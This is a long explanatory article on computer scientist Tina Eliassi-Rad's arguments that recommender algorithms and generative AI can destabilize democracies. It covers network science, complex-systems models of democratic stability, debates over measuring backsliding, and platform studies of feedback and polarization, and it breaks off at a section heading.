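# Tina Eliassi-Rad on Algorithms, Networks, Polarization and Threats to Democracy

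## Who Tina Eliassi-Rad is and what she argues

Tina Eliassi-Rad is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston and an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico devoted to complex systems. A complex system has many interacting parts, and its collective behaviour can't be worked out by studying each part separately. The brain is a standard example, and Eliassi-Rad thinks a democracy is another. Her technical field is machine learning on networks, which means getting computers to find patterns in data about connections between people or things. Since about 2018 she has also argued that the algorithms that choose what people see online can make democracies less stable, and more recently she has argued the same about algorithms that write text for them.

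She took her doctorate at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, according to her biography in *What can science do for democracy?*, EAAMO's notice for one of her talks. She told the podcast host Michael Garfield in *Tina Eliassi-Rad on Democracies as Complex Systems* that she entered graduate school meaning to avoid AI, but took a machine learning class in the mid-1990s with about a dozen other people and loved it. Her first job was at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the American weapons laboratory, where she built statistical indexes of the output of physicists' explosion simulations. After 11 September 2001, much of the funding moved to "connecting the dots" between people, and she moved with it into network research. She later moved to Rutgers and then to Northeastern.

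Two invitations brought her to politics. Around 2016 Danielle Allen of Harvard asked her to give a public talk on AI and ethics, which led her to start working on fairness in machine learning. Then in January 2018 she attended a workshop in Bristol as the machine learning specialist. The physicist Karoline Wiesner and the philosopher Karim Thébault held it, and people from physics, economics, political science and several other fields compared what each meant by stability. They asked whether the recent decline of some democracies could be an instability in the physicist's sense.

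### The argument

Part of her case is a complaint about her own profession. Every machine learning system has an objective function, the quantity its designers want it to maximize. Computer scientists, she told Garfield, need to learn that such an algorithm works inside a society that has feedback, memory, randomness and hierarchy of its own. The announcement of a 2024 lecture, University of Toronto's *Just Machine Learning with Prof. Tina Eliassi-Rad*, puts the same point as a call to remove "optimization blinders". Her argument about democracy is scattered over several talks and interviews. Put in order, it has six links:

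1. Recommenders, the algorithms that choose which posts, products or people to show a user, have attention as their objective function, because attention sells advertising.
2. People act on what a recommender shows them, their actions become its new training data, and so each side keeps changing the other.
3. Generative AI now adds a great deal of text that reads fluently and is not reliable.
4. People who draw on these sources, and talk things over with others who do the same, end up with beliefs that the next conversation can more easily overturn.
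5. Citizens then lose their shared reality, the common stock of facts and experience they need in order to argue and decide together.
6. A democracy without that common stock is less stable.

The links need different kinds of evidence, and some have much more than others. Studies of online platforms are relevant to the first two, since researchers can ask what companies optimize and how a feed affects its users. Feedback complicates this research because the recommender has already influenced the people whose clicks it learns from. Eliassi-Rad told the physicist Sean Carroll in *Tina Eliassi-Rad on AI, Networks, and Epistemic Instability* that it is often unclear who is influencing whom most.

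The third link is a claim about how good the models are, so it will probably become outdated first. Its bluntest version, the June 2024 abstract in Santa Fe Institute's *Just Machine Learning* (2024), describes ChatGPT and Gemini as tools that people treat as experts even though they have no expertise in any field, are prone to falsehoods and are vulnerable to attack. Better models weaken the point about falsehoods, but they do less to weaken the point about attack. In the interview with Carroll, Eliassi-Rad stressed that nobody can prove a chatbot safe from manipulation, a concern that does not depend on how often the chatbot is normally right.

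The argument depends most on the fourth link, and the evidence for it is unusual. Her group's experiments measure how easily large language models (AI systems that learn from text to predict what comes next, and that people use to answer questions and write) give up true beliefs. Working on models was partly deliberate. She told Carroll that she was trying to keep the project from becoming a psychology or social science problem, because those involve so many confounding factors. Using models makes the experiments cleaner, but the argument holds only if citizens behave similarly, and someone still has to show that they do.

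The fifth link rests mostly on argument, and Eliassi-Rad herself has offered a rival explanation for it. In 2021 she told Garfield that shared reality goes away as economic inequality grows. If inequality is the main cause, better recommenders would not bring shared reality back. The sixth link rests on theory and on political scientists' records of democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, rights or norms in a country that had them.

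Her remedies rely heavily on education. She wants the public to know how these tools work, what they do badly, and why people should not let them replace their own judgement. Carroll pointed out that this depends on trust in education, which is itself splitting along party lines in the United States. She replied that teachers should rethink how they "sell" education, which does not really answer the objection. Her regulatory ideas are more concrete. She suggested to Garfield that algorithms with a large effect on people's lives should carry warning labels, as prescription drugs do, because they too have side effects and work differently on different groups. She also thinks that scientists who take US federal money should have to report their methods' assumptions and technical limitations. She says that journal reviewers punish authors for admitting them.

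### The network ideas behind it

Two friends who both like Apple products may have become friends because they like similar things, which network scientists call homophily. Or one may have bought a headset and the other followed, which is influence. Eliassi-Rad explained the difference to Carroll in terms of probability. Homophily means that two people are more likely to be friends given that both like Apple, while influence means that a person is more likely to like Apple given the friendship.

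Homophily and influence are different processes, but they can produce the same pattern in data. If F means "these two are friends" and A means "both like Apple", then P(F | A) > P(F) exactly when P(A | F) > P(A), because each inequality is equivalent to P(A and F) > P(A) × P(F). A snapshot of who knows whom and who owns what therefore cannot distinguish the two processes. Researchers have to find out whether the friendship or the shared preference came first or, better, run an experiment. The same problem comes up with political opinion online. Like-minded users may have formed a cluster by seeking each other out or by persuading one another, and a recommender could have contributed to either.

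According to Eliassi-Rad, social networks form mainly through two processes. The first is the closing of triangles. If I am friends with you and you are friends with Jennifer, I will probably become friends with Jennifer eventually. The second is preferential attachment, the tendency of new links to go to those who already have many. In her words, "everybody wants to connect to a star", so people who are popular early gain even more links.

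Departures from these two patterns are informative. Two people with many friends in common have had plenty of chances to become friends, so if they haven't, that needs explaining. Eliassi-Rad's favourite example is work on Facebook by Jon Kleinberg of Cornell and his colleagues. It pictures a user at the centre of a flower, where each petal is a close-knit group, such as friends from school or from college, with many closed triangles inside it. Someone outside the petals who has links into many of them is usually a sibling or a romantic partner, because the user has been introducing that person around. When those links stop forming, she said, a break-up tends to follow.

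A recommender also has to choose between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means showing people what is popular or what the system already predicts they will like. Exploration means showing them something they are less certain to like, which might turn out better and gives the system more information about them. Eliassi-Rad thinks present recommenders do far too much exploitation. People looking for a book in a library used to find others by accident, and for her those were "the cherry on top of the cake". When she searched for books at Livermore, she got more physics books than when she lived elsewhere, apparently because of the zip code.

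The Livermore story also illustrates what she calls the paradox of big data. The system has an enormous amount of data in total but little about any one person, so it fills the gap with what that person's group likes. This works tolerably for people typical of a majority and badly for everyone else. A recommender that leads with popular items also reproduces preferential attachment, because it shows more people the items that many have already seen. Whether this pushes anyone towards more extreme views is a separate question. When Carroll asked her about it, she cited the motive to capture attention and did not claim a measured effect.

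### Why a missing link proves little

Carroll said he doesn't interact much with his partner on social media because they can talk at home. An analyst with only the online data would see a weak tie, or none. Eliassi-Rad argues more generally that network data are not a closed world, in which anything unrecorded is false. Two people with no recorded link might be strangers, avoid each other, or have lunch together every day.

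This makes it hard to train a program to predict friendships. The program needs examples of pairs who are friends and pairs who are not, but examples of non-friends are hard to find. If the programmer treats every unrecorded pair as non-friends, some of the training examples will be wrong. She told Garfield that one of her research problems is deciding which nodes to query next in an incomplete network to learn the most about the rest.

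She harshly criticizes colleagues who skip the issue. She told Carroll that machine learning researchers often accept a network without asking who collected it or what errors it contains, and then turn each person in it into a vector of perhaps 16,000 numbers with no margin of uncertainty. Network scientists who come from physics or social science are more likely to ask where the data came from.

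Grouping people is just as risky. "Community detection" software sorts the members of a network into clusters, but Eliassi-Rad cited a result by Leto Peel, Aaron Clauset and a colleague that no single grouping is the true one. Different objective functions produce different clusters, and most people belong to several. This matters for measuring polarization, which here means the separation of people into opposed groups by opinion, because the number of groups found depends partly on the method used. Members of two groups that look separate on one platform may also work together or belong to the same families.

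### Papers, talks and model tests

Two papers came out of the Bristol meeting. Wiesner led *Stability of democracies* (2018), which has ten authors, including Eliassi-Rad. *What science can do for democracy* (2020), which has nine authors with Eliassi-Rad listed first, adds policy recommendations. A third paper, *Measuring algorithmically infused societies* (2021), led by Claudia Wagner, deals with how to measure societies in which human and algorithmic behaviour have become hard to separate. The claims in each paper belong to all its authors.

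Her own voice is clearest in the interviews. Her conversation with Garfield for the Santa Fe Institute's podcast is mostly about inequality, biased data and institutions. It came out in December 2021, judging by the notice in Complexity Digest's *Tina Eliassi-Rad on Democracies as Complex Systems* (2021). Generative AI is central to the later Carroll interview, which Network Science Institute's *Tina Eliassi-Rad on AI, Networks, and Epistemic Instability* (2025) dates to 13 January 2025. Between the two interviews, she gave versions of a lecture called "Just Machine Learning" in Toronto in January 2024, as Data Sciences Institute's *Just Machine Learning* (2024) records, and at a theatre in Santa Fe that June. The June abstract already contains the claim that generative AI increases "epistemic instability", her term for how easily new talk or context overturns a belief.

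Other appearances show her interest in a subject but not her views on it. In November 2024 she and Karine Mellata, who runs the company Intrinsic, gave the opening remarks at a closed online seminar in the CounterBalance series, on the ethics of using AI to work out what online posts mean. The Santa Fe Institute published a description of the seminar, but the organizers wrote it. In December 2025 she spoke in the session on information at the International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy, held at Yale; the agenda from IWORD (2025) lists the speakers but not their remarks. She has also kept up her technical work. Her plenary talk in the Fields Institute's *Rethinking Optimization through Hypergraphs* was about networks in which one link can join more than two things, and included a method for using them to solve hard optimization problems.

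Hypergraphs also figure in the plan she described to Carroll. She wanted to represent conversations among groups of people and chatbots as hypergraphs, simulate them, and look for early signs that a whole society is about to change its mind, for instance about vaccines. She called it work in progress. Three papers since then have taken up parts of the problem, all of them with language models as the subjects:

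- Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 models a context of made-up or fictional statements and then checked whether they still accepted true ones. They often did not, and invented names the models had never met generally did more damage than familiar fiction.
- Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, put 48 model-driven agents at a time into simulated social networks and let them exchange beliefs for ten rounds. Giving the agents different social roles hardly changed how far they ended up agreeing. Mixing in models with specialist training changed it a lot.
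- Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, scored each belief of 12 models by how well it holds up alongside the other things the model does not reject. Between beliefs that a model held with similar confidence, those with lower scores moved more, on average, under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area.

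## Theory of democracy as a system that can lose stability

Political scientists used to assume that a country that became a democracy would remain one. Eliassi-Rad, Farrell and colleagues call this assumption a "one-way ratchet" in *What science can do for democracy* (2020). In her 2021 interview with Garfield, Eliassi-Rad gave Germany as a counterexample, since it was a democracy before the Third Reich.

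The dominant model in political science and economics treats democratic institutions as "self-enforcing", meaning that nobody with the power to break the rules gains by doing so. On this view, political turbulence within the institutions doesn't damage them, however severe it is. Eliassi-Rad and her co-authors think the turbulence can change the institutions.

Scholars had many theories about how dictatorships become democracies but very few about the reverse. "We lack the theory", Wiesner said in Complexity Science Hub's *Complexity Science Can Help to Understand Democracy*, and the Bristol workshop was her attempt to start developing one. *Stability of democracies*, by Wiesner, Birdi and colleagues (2018), took up 17 pages in a physics journal, while the 2020 paper is four pages long and more political. Both papers used the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which scores countries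 from 0 to 10, as evidence of change. Hungary's score fell throughout 2006–2017, and the United States' score fell from just above 8 to just below it.

### Stability and robustness

Researchers in many fields use "stability", "robustness" and "resilience" almost interchangeably, but Wiesner and colleagues distinguish the first two. They define stability as a system's persistence over time and resistance to disturbance, and robustness as how little its overall behaviour is affected by changes in its small-scale parts.

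Eliassi-Rad gave Garfield one example of a system that isn't stable and one of a system that isn't robust. A ball on top of a peak isn't stable, because the slightest push sends it down. An image classifier isn't robust if altering a pixel or adding some noise changes its label for a picture from panda to gibbon. The panda example is about whether two nearly identical inputs give the same result, and time plays no part in it. A system can have either property without the other. For a democracy, robustness would mean that courts and elections work much the same whoever holds the posts, and stability would mean that they still work after a financial crash, or after a president refuses to accept a fair defeat.

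A ball in a valley is a better picture of an established democracy. It rolls back after a small push, but a hard enough push carries it over the ridge into another valley, which might represent an autocracy. The positions from which the ball rolls back form what mathematicians call a basin of attraction, and the basin's width determines how large a shock the system can withstand. Wiesner and colleagues add that this picture is still too simple for a society, because people adapt to shocks and so reshape the valley while the ball is moving.

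Feedback determines what happens after the push. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does. Positive feedback, which isn't necessarily good, amplifies the change. For example, warming melts polar ice, and the smaller ice sheet reflects less sunlight, which speeds up the warming.

### Five features

The 2020 paper names five features of complex systems that matter for democracy. Eliassi-Rad and her co-authors think several of these features do harm when there is either too little or too much of them.

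**Randomness** keeps a group from getting stuck. The paper cites an experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis in which human groups performed better after the experimenters added a few automated players that behaved partly at random. Unplanned exchanges between citizens have a similar effect in democracies, so bad ideas don't last long. Above a critical level, though, randomness causes chaos. When Garfield asked how to find that level, Eliassi-Rad said it depended on the context, and that it might sometimes be better to keep people apart than to add randomness.

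Chaos would destroy a democracy's **consensual norms**. A democracy needs a minimum of agreement on the rules and some confidence in its institutions, or the belief that the process is unfair can spread from person to person. Eliassi-Rad and her colleagues suggest that Russian probing of the American voting system in 2016 may have helped to set off a belief among Republicans who expected to lose that the winners had rigged the election. People who have given up on the "establishment" may then welcome a politician who lies openly, because the lies show contempt for it. Algorithms can add to the distrust. Automated predictions about reoffending, hiring or lending often treat some groups unfairly because the data under-represent them, and people who notice this have another reason to think the system is against them. Too much agreement is also a danger. In the 2018 paper, Wiesner and colleagues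 cite the Anasazi of the American Southwest, whose elaborate rules and traditions are thought to have slowed their response to a changing environment until their society collapsed.

Diversity gives a society more viewpoints to draw on, much as genetically varied beehives survive better than uniform ones. It becomes a problem when citizens no longer share enough knowledge to agree on anything, and Wiesner and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. One is the echo chamber, a group whose members hear mainly from each other. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about how important echo chambers are, but worry that people inside one overestimate how many others agree with them. In an Australian survey they cite, only 5–7% of respondents denied that the climate was changing, but those respondents thought that 43–49% of the population agreed with them. People who believe their view is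 that common are harder to persuade. Social media can create the same illusion for any fringe view, because among more than a billion users somebody will share it.

The other route is "flooding", a term from Margaret Roberts's book on Chinese censorship. Someone fills social media with so many conflicting views that readers either lose interest in politics or settle for crude propaganda. This can work without anyone banning the truth. So a platform could harm shared knowledge by showing people too few views or too many, and the paper gives no way to tell which is happening.

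**Dynamics** covers movement between basins. Eliassi-Rad and her co-authors concede that they can sketch only the rough contours of democracy's basins. They point to the power of small, consistent minorities, and the 2018 paper describes a model of this by the physicist Serge Galam. Simulated people, each holding one of two opinions, meet in small groups. "Floaters" adopt the local majority's view, "contrarians" oppose it and "inflexibles" never change. If everyone is a floater, an opinion needs 50% support at the start to take over the whole population. With contrarians and inflexibles present, the requirement can fall to 10%. Some people conclude from such results that a democracy should restrict debate. Eliassi-Rad and her co-authors disagree, and side with a remark attributed to Tocqueville that democracies start more fires but also put more out.

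**Feedback** is the feature Wiesner and colleagues develop most fully, and their main example is money. Rich people can influence institutions in ways that make them richer, which gives them more to spend on influence. In the United States, the top 1% received 10% of all income in 1979 and about 20% in 2013. Wiesner and colleagues think most voters don't notice the process until a financial shock, when the costs fall on everybody else. Unchecked, it could turn a democracy into a de facto oligarchy. Angry citizens may organize against it, which would be negative feedback, but they need political knowledge and access to public debate to do so. The 2018 paper describes a second loop between partisan media and their audiences, which social media companies reinforce by ranking posts for engagement.

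*A systems framework for remedying dysfunction in U.S. democracy* (Wang, Cervas and colleagues, 2021) applies the same ideas to American institutions. It classes gerrymandering, in which legislators redraw their own districts, as positive feedback, and vetoes and judicial review as negative feedback. More negative feedback isn't always better, because a country with too many vetoes can't govern, though removing too many can let one party's advantage keep growing.

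### A worked example of cascading distrust

Neither joint paper shows a cascade step by step, so the following illustration adapts a classic model from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, meaning the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. Here, the people are voters deciding whether to declare publicly that an election was rigged.

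In a group of 100 people, each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks up unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would speak up and nobody would join.

The average threshold has moved from 49.5 to 49.51. No opinion poll could tell the two crowds apart, and yet one ends in universal distrust and the other in a lone crank. In the terms used above, the outcome isn't robust. Granovetter's general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

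r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops where F(r) = r. To forecast the result, an analyst needs the whole curve F and not just its average. This is a good reason for the warning in the 2020 paper that no generally reliable measure exists of whether a message will catch on. People also hide their thresholds. The paper cites the economist Timur Kuran's work on "preference falsification", in which people conceal what they want under social pressure, so that a hated regime looks secure until the week it falls.

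The warning may be a little too strong. If one more person in the second crowd spoke up at random, the two speakers would satisfy both people with threshold 2, and the cascade would run to the end. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated such accidents in crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25, making each person deviate from the threshold rule about 3% of the time on average. Without the deviations, a quarter of the crowds joined almost completely and the rest stalled, but with them every crowd joined within about 25 steps. A little individual randomness made the group more predictable, although groups of ten stayed erratic, as did some larger crowds with less interest in joining.

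This also complicates the case for randomness. Macy and Evtushenko cite the Shirado and Christakis experiment, which the 2020 paper also cites, as evidence that noise can shake a group out of a position where it is stuck. But noise does harm if it shakes a group out of trusting its elections.

### Six recommendations

Eliassi-Rad and her co-authors end with six recommendations. The first three need government action, and the other three are for grassroots campaigners.

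1. Entrench diversity by regulation, for instance with citizens' assemblies.
2. Monitor feedback, above all between wealth and political power. Sharp limits on political spending, with strict transparency, would weaken that loop.
3. Ensure connectivity between citizens and the system. Paper ballots let anyone check a count afterwards, and rules on balanced content and transparency for social media would limit the fragmentation of knowledge.
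4. Recruit credible communicators in parts of the network that don't trust you. Campaigners against the social costs of American prisons made headway only after conservatives who had been in prison themselves spoke up.
5. Accept that you can't control a message once it spreads. Climate scientists at the University of Arizona knew that opponents would quote their released e-mails selectively, so they published the context first.
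6. Persist, because opinion can flip suddenly after years in which nothing seemed to happen.

Ireland is the main case for the first recommendation. Its citizens' assemblies gave randomly chosen people time and expert testimony, and helped design a series of referendums through which the country accepted gay marriage and overturned its ban on abortion. Eliassi-Rad and her coauthors think such bodies resist the destabilizing forces described above, since members meet people unlike themselves and hear evidence before deciding. Randomly chosen members also bring in more of the public's knowledge than a political elite whose members tend to think alike. The Irish case makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how much the assemblies contributed to a change of opinion that also had other causes.

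Eliassi-Rad praised the Irish assemblies to Garfield in 2021, but she was much less warm about redesigning democracy in general. She listed sortition (choosing decision-makers by lot), liquid democracy, in which people delegate their votes to others, and quadratic voting, in which people buy extra votes at a rising price on the questions they care most about. She called quadratic voting "markets for voting" and the whole list "really horrible". She complained that when one form of democracy disappoints people, they switch to another without addressing who holds power. Her criticism is hard to reconcile with the paper, which welcomes experiments with voting rules and relies on sortition for its best example. Perhaps she saw the Irish assemblies as different because they advised and the voters still decided, but she didn't say so.

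Some choices between voting rules may be easier to test than the recommendations. *Vulnerability of democratic electoral systems* (2023) simulated elections under outside influence and found that plurality systems, where the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, were less stable than proportional representation.

### Where are the thresholds?

The 2020 paper recommends that governments increase diversity, but also says that flooding raises it to an "intolerable level". Both could be right, but governments can't apply the advice without knowing what level is tolerable. The paper gives no number for this or for any other feature. The 2018 paper states that the study "did not involve any underlying data". Without thresholds, someone using the theory can explain a democracy's collapse afterwards as too much of some feature, and its survival as the right amount.

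One physicist did produce a number. Gros (2017), in *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics*, reduced a democracy to two quantities: D, the state of its institutions, and V, the values of its voters. Institutions move towards what voters wanted T years ago, because elections and legislation take time:

T_D × dD/dt = V(t − T) − D(t)

T_V × dV/dt = σ(D(t)) − V(t)

Here T_D and T_V set how slowly institutions and values adjust, and σ is a falling curve because people press less for democracy when they already have plenty. Gros set T and T_D at 4 years and T_V at 15. If the curve is gentle, the system settles down after a shock. Once its steepness passes about 11.4, the system keeps swinging back and forth over decades. Gros estimated that the danger begins when voters' values shift over less than about 7 to 15 months. This claim is at least falsifiable, and faster communication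 would increase the danger. But the threshold applies to the model, not to any country. When Gros assumed that old demands fade gradually instead of arriving after a fixed delay, the critical steepness roughly doubled, to 24.

*Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (2024) uses records of real countries and models each country as a particle drifting through a space of political characteristics. Consolidated democracies moved less than ordinary random drift would produce, while electoral autocracies, which hold elections without real democracy, moved much more when they were close to breaking down. The ratchet view therefore had some basis, since established democracies tended to change little over the twentieth century.

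The most direct recent attempt to predict breakdown is Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge's *Trajectory-Aware Reliability Modeling of Democratic Systems* (2026). They used a program to learn which of 15 indicators tend to drag others down, based on data from 139 countries over about 35 years, and then forecast each country's path five years ahead. This is close to what the Bristol group had in mind, because it treats decline as something that spreads between institutions. For most indicators, the forecasts beat a Cox model, a standard statistical method that estimates risk from a country's present condition. Compared with another simple model, the network approach did better on elected officials and local government but worse on clean elections and civil participation, where the current score already contained most of the useful information. The team defined failure as an indicator falling into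 the lowest fifth of its past values. They had to choose this threshold themselves, since nobody has yet found where a democracy actually tips.

### Stable for whom?

Stability is desirable only if the system is worth keeping, since autocracies can be stable too. The cascade that destroys trust in a fair election is mathematically the same as one that brings down a dictator. Macy and Evtushenko's examples of surprise cascades are the Arab Spring and the fall of the Soviet Union.

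Eliassi-Rad came close to making this objection herself. She told Garfield that the Bristol participants had tried to imagine a model of democracy with a single parameter. Some chose freedom of speech, others the separation of powers or equal treatment under the law, depending on where they grew up. She pointed out that a dictatorship could provide equal treatment. She also said that a society could grow to any size if someone controlled the information its people received. Her basic definition of democracy, collective decision-making plus equality among the participants, rules out that kind of stability, but it comes from political philosophy, not the physics.

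### Is democracy declining?

The theory sets out to explain backsliding, so it matters how much backsliding there is. Little and Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the evidence for a worldwide decline comes almost entirely from experts' judgements. Experts answer questions such as whether an election was "free and fair", and their standards may have become stricter as news coverage of dying democracies increased. V-Dem, a Gothenburg-based project that runs the largest such survey, corrects for some experts being harsher than others, but it assumes that each expert's harshness stays the same over time.

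Little and Meng turned to facts that need little judgement. They reasoned that if leaders were dismantling democracy, governing parties should be losing fewer elections, but the rate at which those parties lost had hardly changed since the late 1990s. Of 234 leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018, 60 tried to get round it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend. All 60 led authoritarian or hybrid regimes. The number of journalists in jail had risen since about 2000, while murders of journalists had fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng accept that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid, but they question the global trend. Their data stop around 2020 or 2021.

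In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia (2024) disputed the charge of bias on behalf of Freedom House, the American organization that publishes one of the main indices. Freedom House scores civil liberties as well as political rights, so a country's rating can fall while its elections stay competitive. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) took a middle position. It used observable facts to predict the experts' scores and found at most a modest decline, which began later than some indices suggest. Freedom House's scores fitted the observable facts worst. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) noted that all sides agree that backsliding is happening in at least some countries.

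V-Dem's figures have since worsened. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 92 autocracies, home to 74% of the world's people, and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They find 18 countries becoming more democratic and 44 becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005. The size of the decline depends heavily on how countries are averaged. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy is back to where it was in 1995, 10% below its 2012 peak. If countries are weighted by population, it is back to where it was in 1978, 30% below its 2003 peak.

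These are still experts' scores, so Little and Meng's objection applies to them. But Little and Meng's own method could miss the kind of decline seen in the United States. Nord and colleagues report that their score for Congress's power to check the president fell by a third in 2025, while the electoral parts of American democracy remained stable "for now". An index based mainly on who wins elections would show little change.

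A few clear cases such as Hungary are enough to refute the ratchet view on either reading. The dispute matters more for the argument about algorithms. Recommenders spread across most of the world in the same years, so if they were a major cause of instability, one would expect a broad decline. If the average decline were modest and concentrated in particular countries, there would be less for recommenders to explain, and local causes such as inequality or a determined leader would carry more weight.

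## Evidence from online platforms on feedback and polarization

Eliassi-Rad's argument depends on recommenders and their users changing each other. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo et al., 2023; journal version 2025), which she co-wrote, describes how this happens. People choose among the things a platform shows them, and the platform records their choices. The recommender trains on those records and then selects what people see next, which affects their next choices and so the next round of training. The paper calls this mutual influence human-AI coevolution.

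On social media, the feedback loop involves accounts as well as posts. The accounts a user already follows influence which new ones the platform suggests, and every suggestion the user accepts influences later suggestions. Pedreschi and colleagues think recommenders differ from earlier influences on people's choices, such as librarians and television advertisements, because they are on every platform, tailor their suggestions to each person, record the results and can retrain quickly with little human oversight. The researchers say the loop could amplify or reduce polarization, and that too little is known to tell which.

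In her interview with Carroll, Eliassi-Rad attributes polarization partly to platforms showing people whatever will hold their attention, including things that a close contact found interesting. She also says that people on the fringe, who once had trouble making themselves heard, can now find each other online, decide that they are "bigger than the fringe" and believe they are in the middle. This is how an echo chamber could produce the misjudgement that the Australian survey found among people who denied climate change.

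Fringe groups can find each other without a ranking algorithm, for example on an old-fashioned forum. An experiment that switches off a platform's ranking therefore tests Eliassi-Rad's point about attention but provides little evidence about the fringe. The choice of measure also matters, since some researchers measure whether opinions move apart and others measure affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters.

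### A worked example with clicks

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that sends police to the places with the most recorded crime. Officers discover crime only where they go, so the records grow fastest in the neighbourhoods they already patrol. The team modelled this as an urn of balls, with a colour for each neighbourhood. Each day someone draws a ball and an officer visits the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added to the urn.

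The model also fits a feed. The numbers below are an illustration and don't come from any platform. Suppose a feed shows angry posts and calm posts in proportion to past clicks, and users click on 11% of the angry posts and 10% of the calm ones. The feed starts with 500 of each, which get 55 and 50 clicks. If the recommender retrains on those clicks alone, the angry share of the next batch is 55/105, or 52.4%. In general, if the angry share is x, the next one is

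0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)).

The ratio of angry to calm posts grows by 10% each round. The angry share reaches 72% after 10 rounds, 91% after 24 and 99% after 48, even though users only slightly prefer angry posts and their preferences don't change.

In the urn model, the recommender keeps every click. Ensign and colleagues proved that the kind with the higher click rate still takes over completely in the end, but this can take a very long time. With these click rates and an even start, total clicks would have to grow about 17-billion-fold before the angry share reached 90%. The speed of the takeover therefore depends heavily on how much old data the recommender keeps. If both kinds had the same click rate, the feed would settle at a random split that depended on the first few clicks, rather than at 50–50.

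Ensign and colleagues also found a simple correction, which is to count each click with a probability equal to the current share of the other kind of post. Suppose 900 of 1,000 posts are angry and get 99 clicks, while the 100 calm ones get 10. The recommender counts a tenth of the angry clicks, about 9.9, and nine tenths of the calm ones, which is 9. The ratio is again 11 to 10, and the split settles near 52 to 48. When the team simulated two neighbourhoods of Oakland, the uncorrected model eventually sent every patrol to one of them, although that neighbourhood's true share of the crime was 56.7%. The corrected model came close to the true share.

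Crimes that residents reported weakened the runaway feedback in the policing model but didn't stop it. Searches and links from friends might have a similar effect on a platform. The correction is also limited, because it makes the feed match click rates, which don't measure whether people are glad they clicked.

### What observers can see

Pedreschi and colleagues sort research on recommenders in two ways. Empirical studies use data from real platforms, while simulations generate their data from a model. Controlled studies compare groups that receive different recommendations, while observational ones watch a single system. An observational study can cover millions of people but cannot easily separate the recommender's influence from the users' own tastes. A controlled experiment can, though usually only for a few weeks and often only with the platform's help. A simulation can model the feedback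 loop over years, but its results depend on what the modeller assumed about people.

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 papers, 53 of them about social media. The observational studies of YouTube it covers have contradictory results. One followed users across 330,000 videos and found that recommendations led from milder to more extreme channels. Another examined the browsing histories of 310,000 people and found little sign of this. A third used 360 automated accounts and found that YouTube steered them away from the extremes. Results for Facebook also conflict. A study of 10 million American users concluded that their own choices limited the range of news they saw more than the ranking did, whereas a later study of 208 million users concluded that the ranking increased ideological separation. Some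 of these differences may be real, since the platforms kept changing their algorithms between studies.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used automated accounts on X during that year's presidential election. Compared with politically balanced accounts, left-leaning accounts saw more from left-leaning users and less from right-leaning users, and right-leaning accounts saw the reverse. This fits the part of the feedback loop in which a recommender learns which side someone favors and shows them more from that side. Because automated accounts have no opinions, the audit can't show whether anyone's views changed.

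### Experiments on Twitter and YouTube

Twitter ran the largest experiment for its own purposes. When it introduced a personalized timeline in 2016, it left out a random 1% of its users, who kept seeing posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users. It measured how far posts by legislators in seven countries travelled between April and August 2020. An amplification of 0% means a post was equally likely to reach a user in either group, and 100% means it was twice as likely to reach someone with the personalized timeline.

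The main right-wing party got more amplification than the main left-wing party in all seven countries except Germany. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Individual politicians' amplification had no significant association with their party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap, so equal boosts to individuals can add up to a different total reach for each party.

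The experiment only partly supports the idea that attention-seeking algorithms favour extremes. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones, but strongly partisan American news sources got more than neutral ones. Huszár and colleagues measured what people saw, not what they came to believe. Their comparison probably understates the effect, since people with the old timeline still saw posts that others had found through the new one.

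In *Do Search Algorithms Endanger Democracy?*, Cho and colleagues did measure opinions. In a laboratory, they manipulated the search and watch histories that YouTube's recommender used, then showed 108 undergraduates the political videos it selected. Videos based on a student's own search preferences strengthened the link between the student's political emotions and ideology, and increased affective polarization. Pedreschi and colleagues class this as an observational study, but by their own definitions it looks like a controlled one. They take it to mean that a recommender can polarize people, mainly through their existing preferences. That fits a feedback loop well, but 108 students watching videos in a laboratory are a small basis for conclusions about a country.

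### Switching the algorithm off, and on

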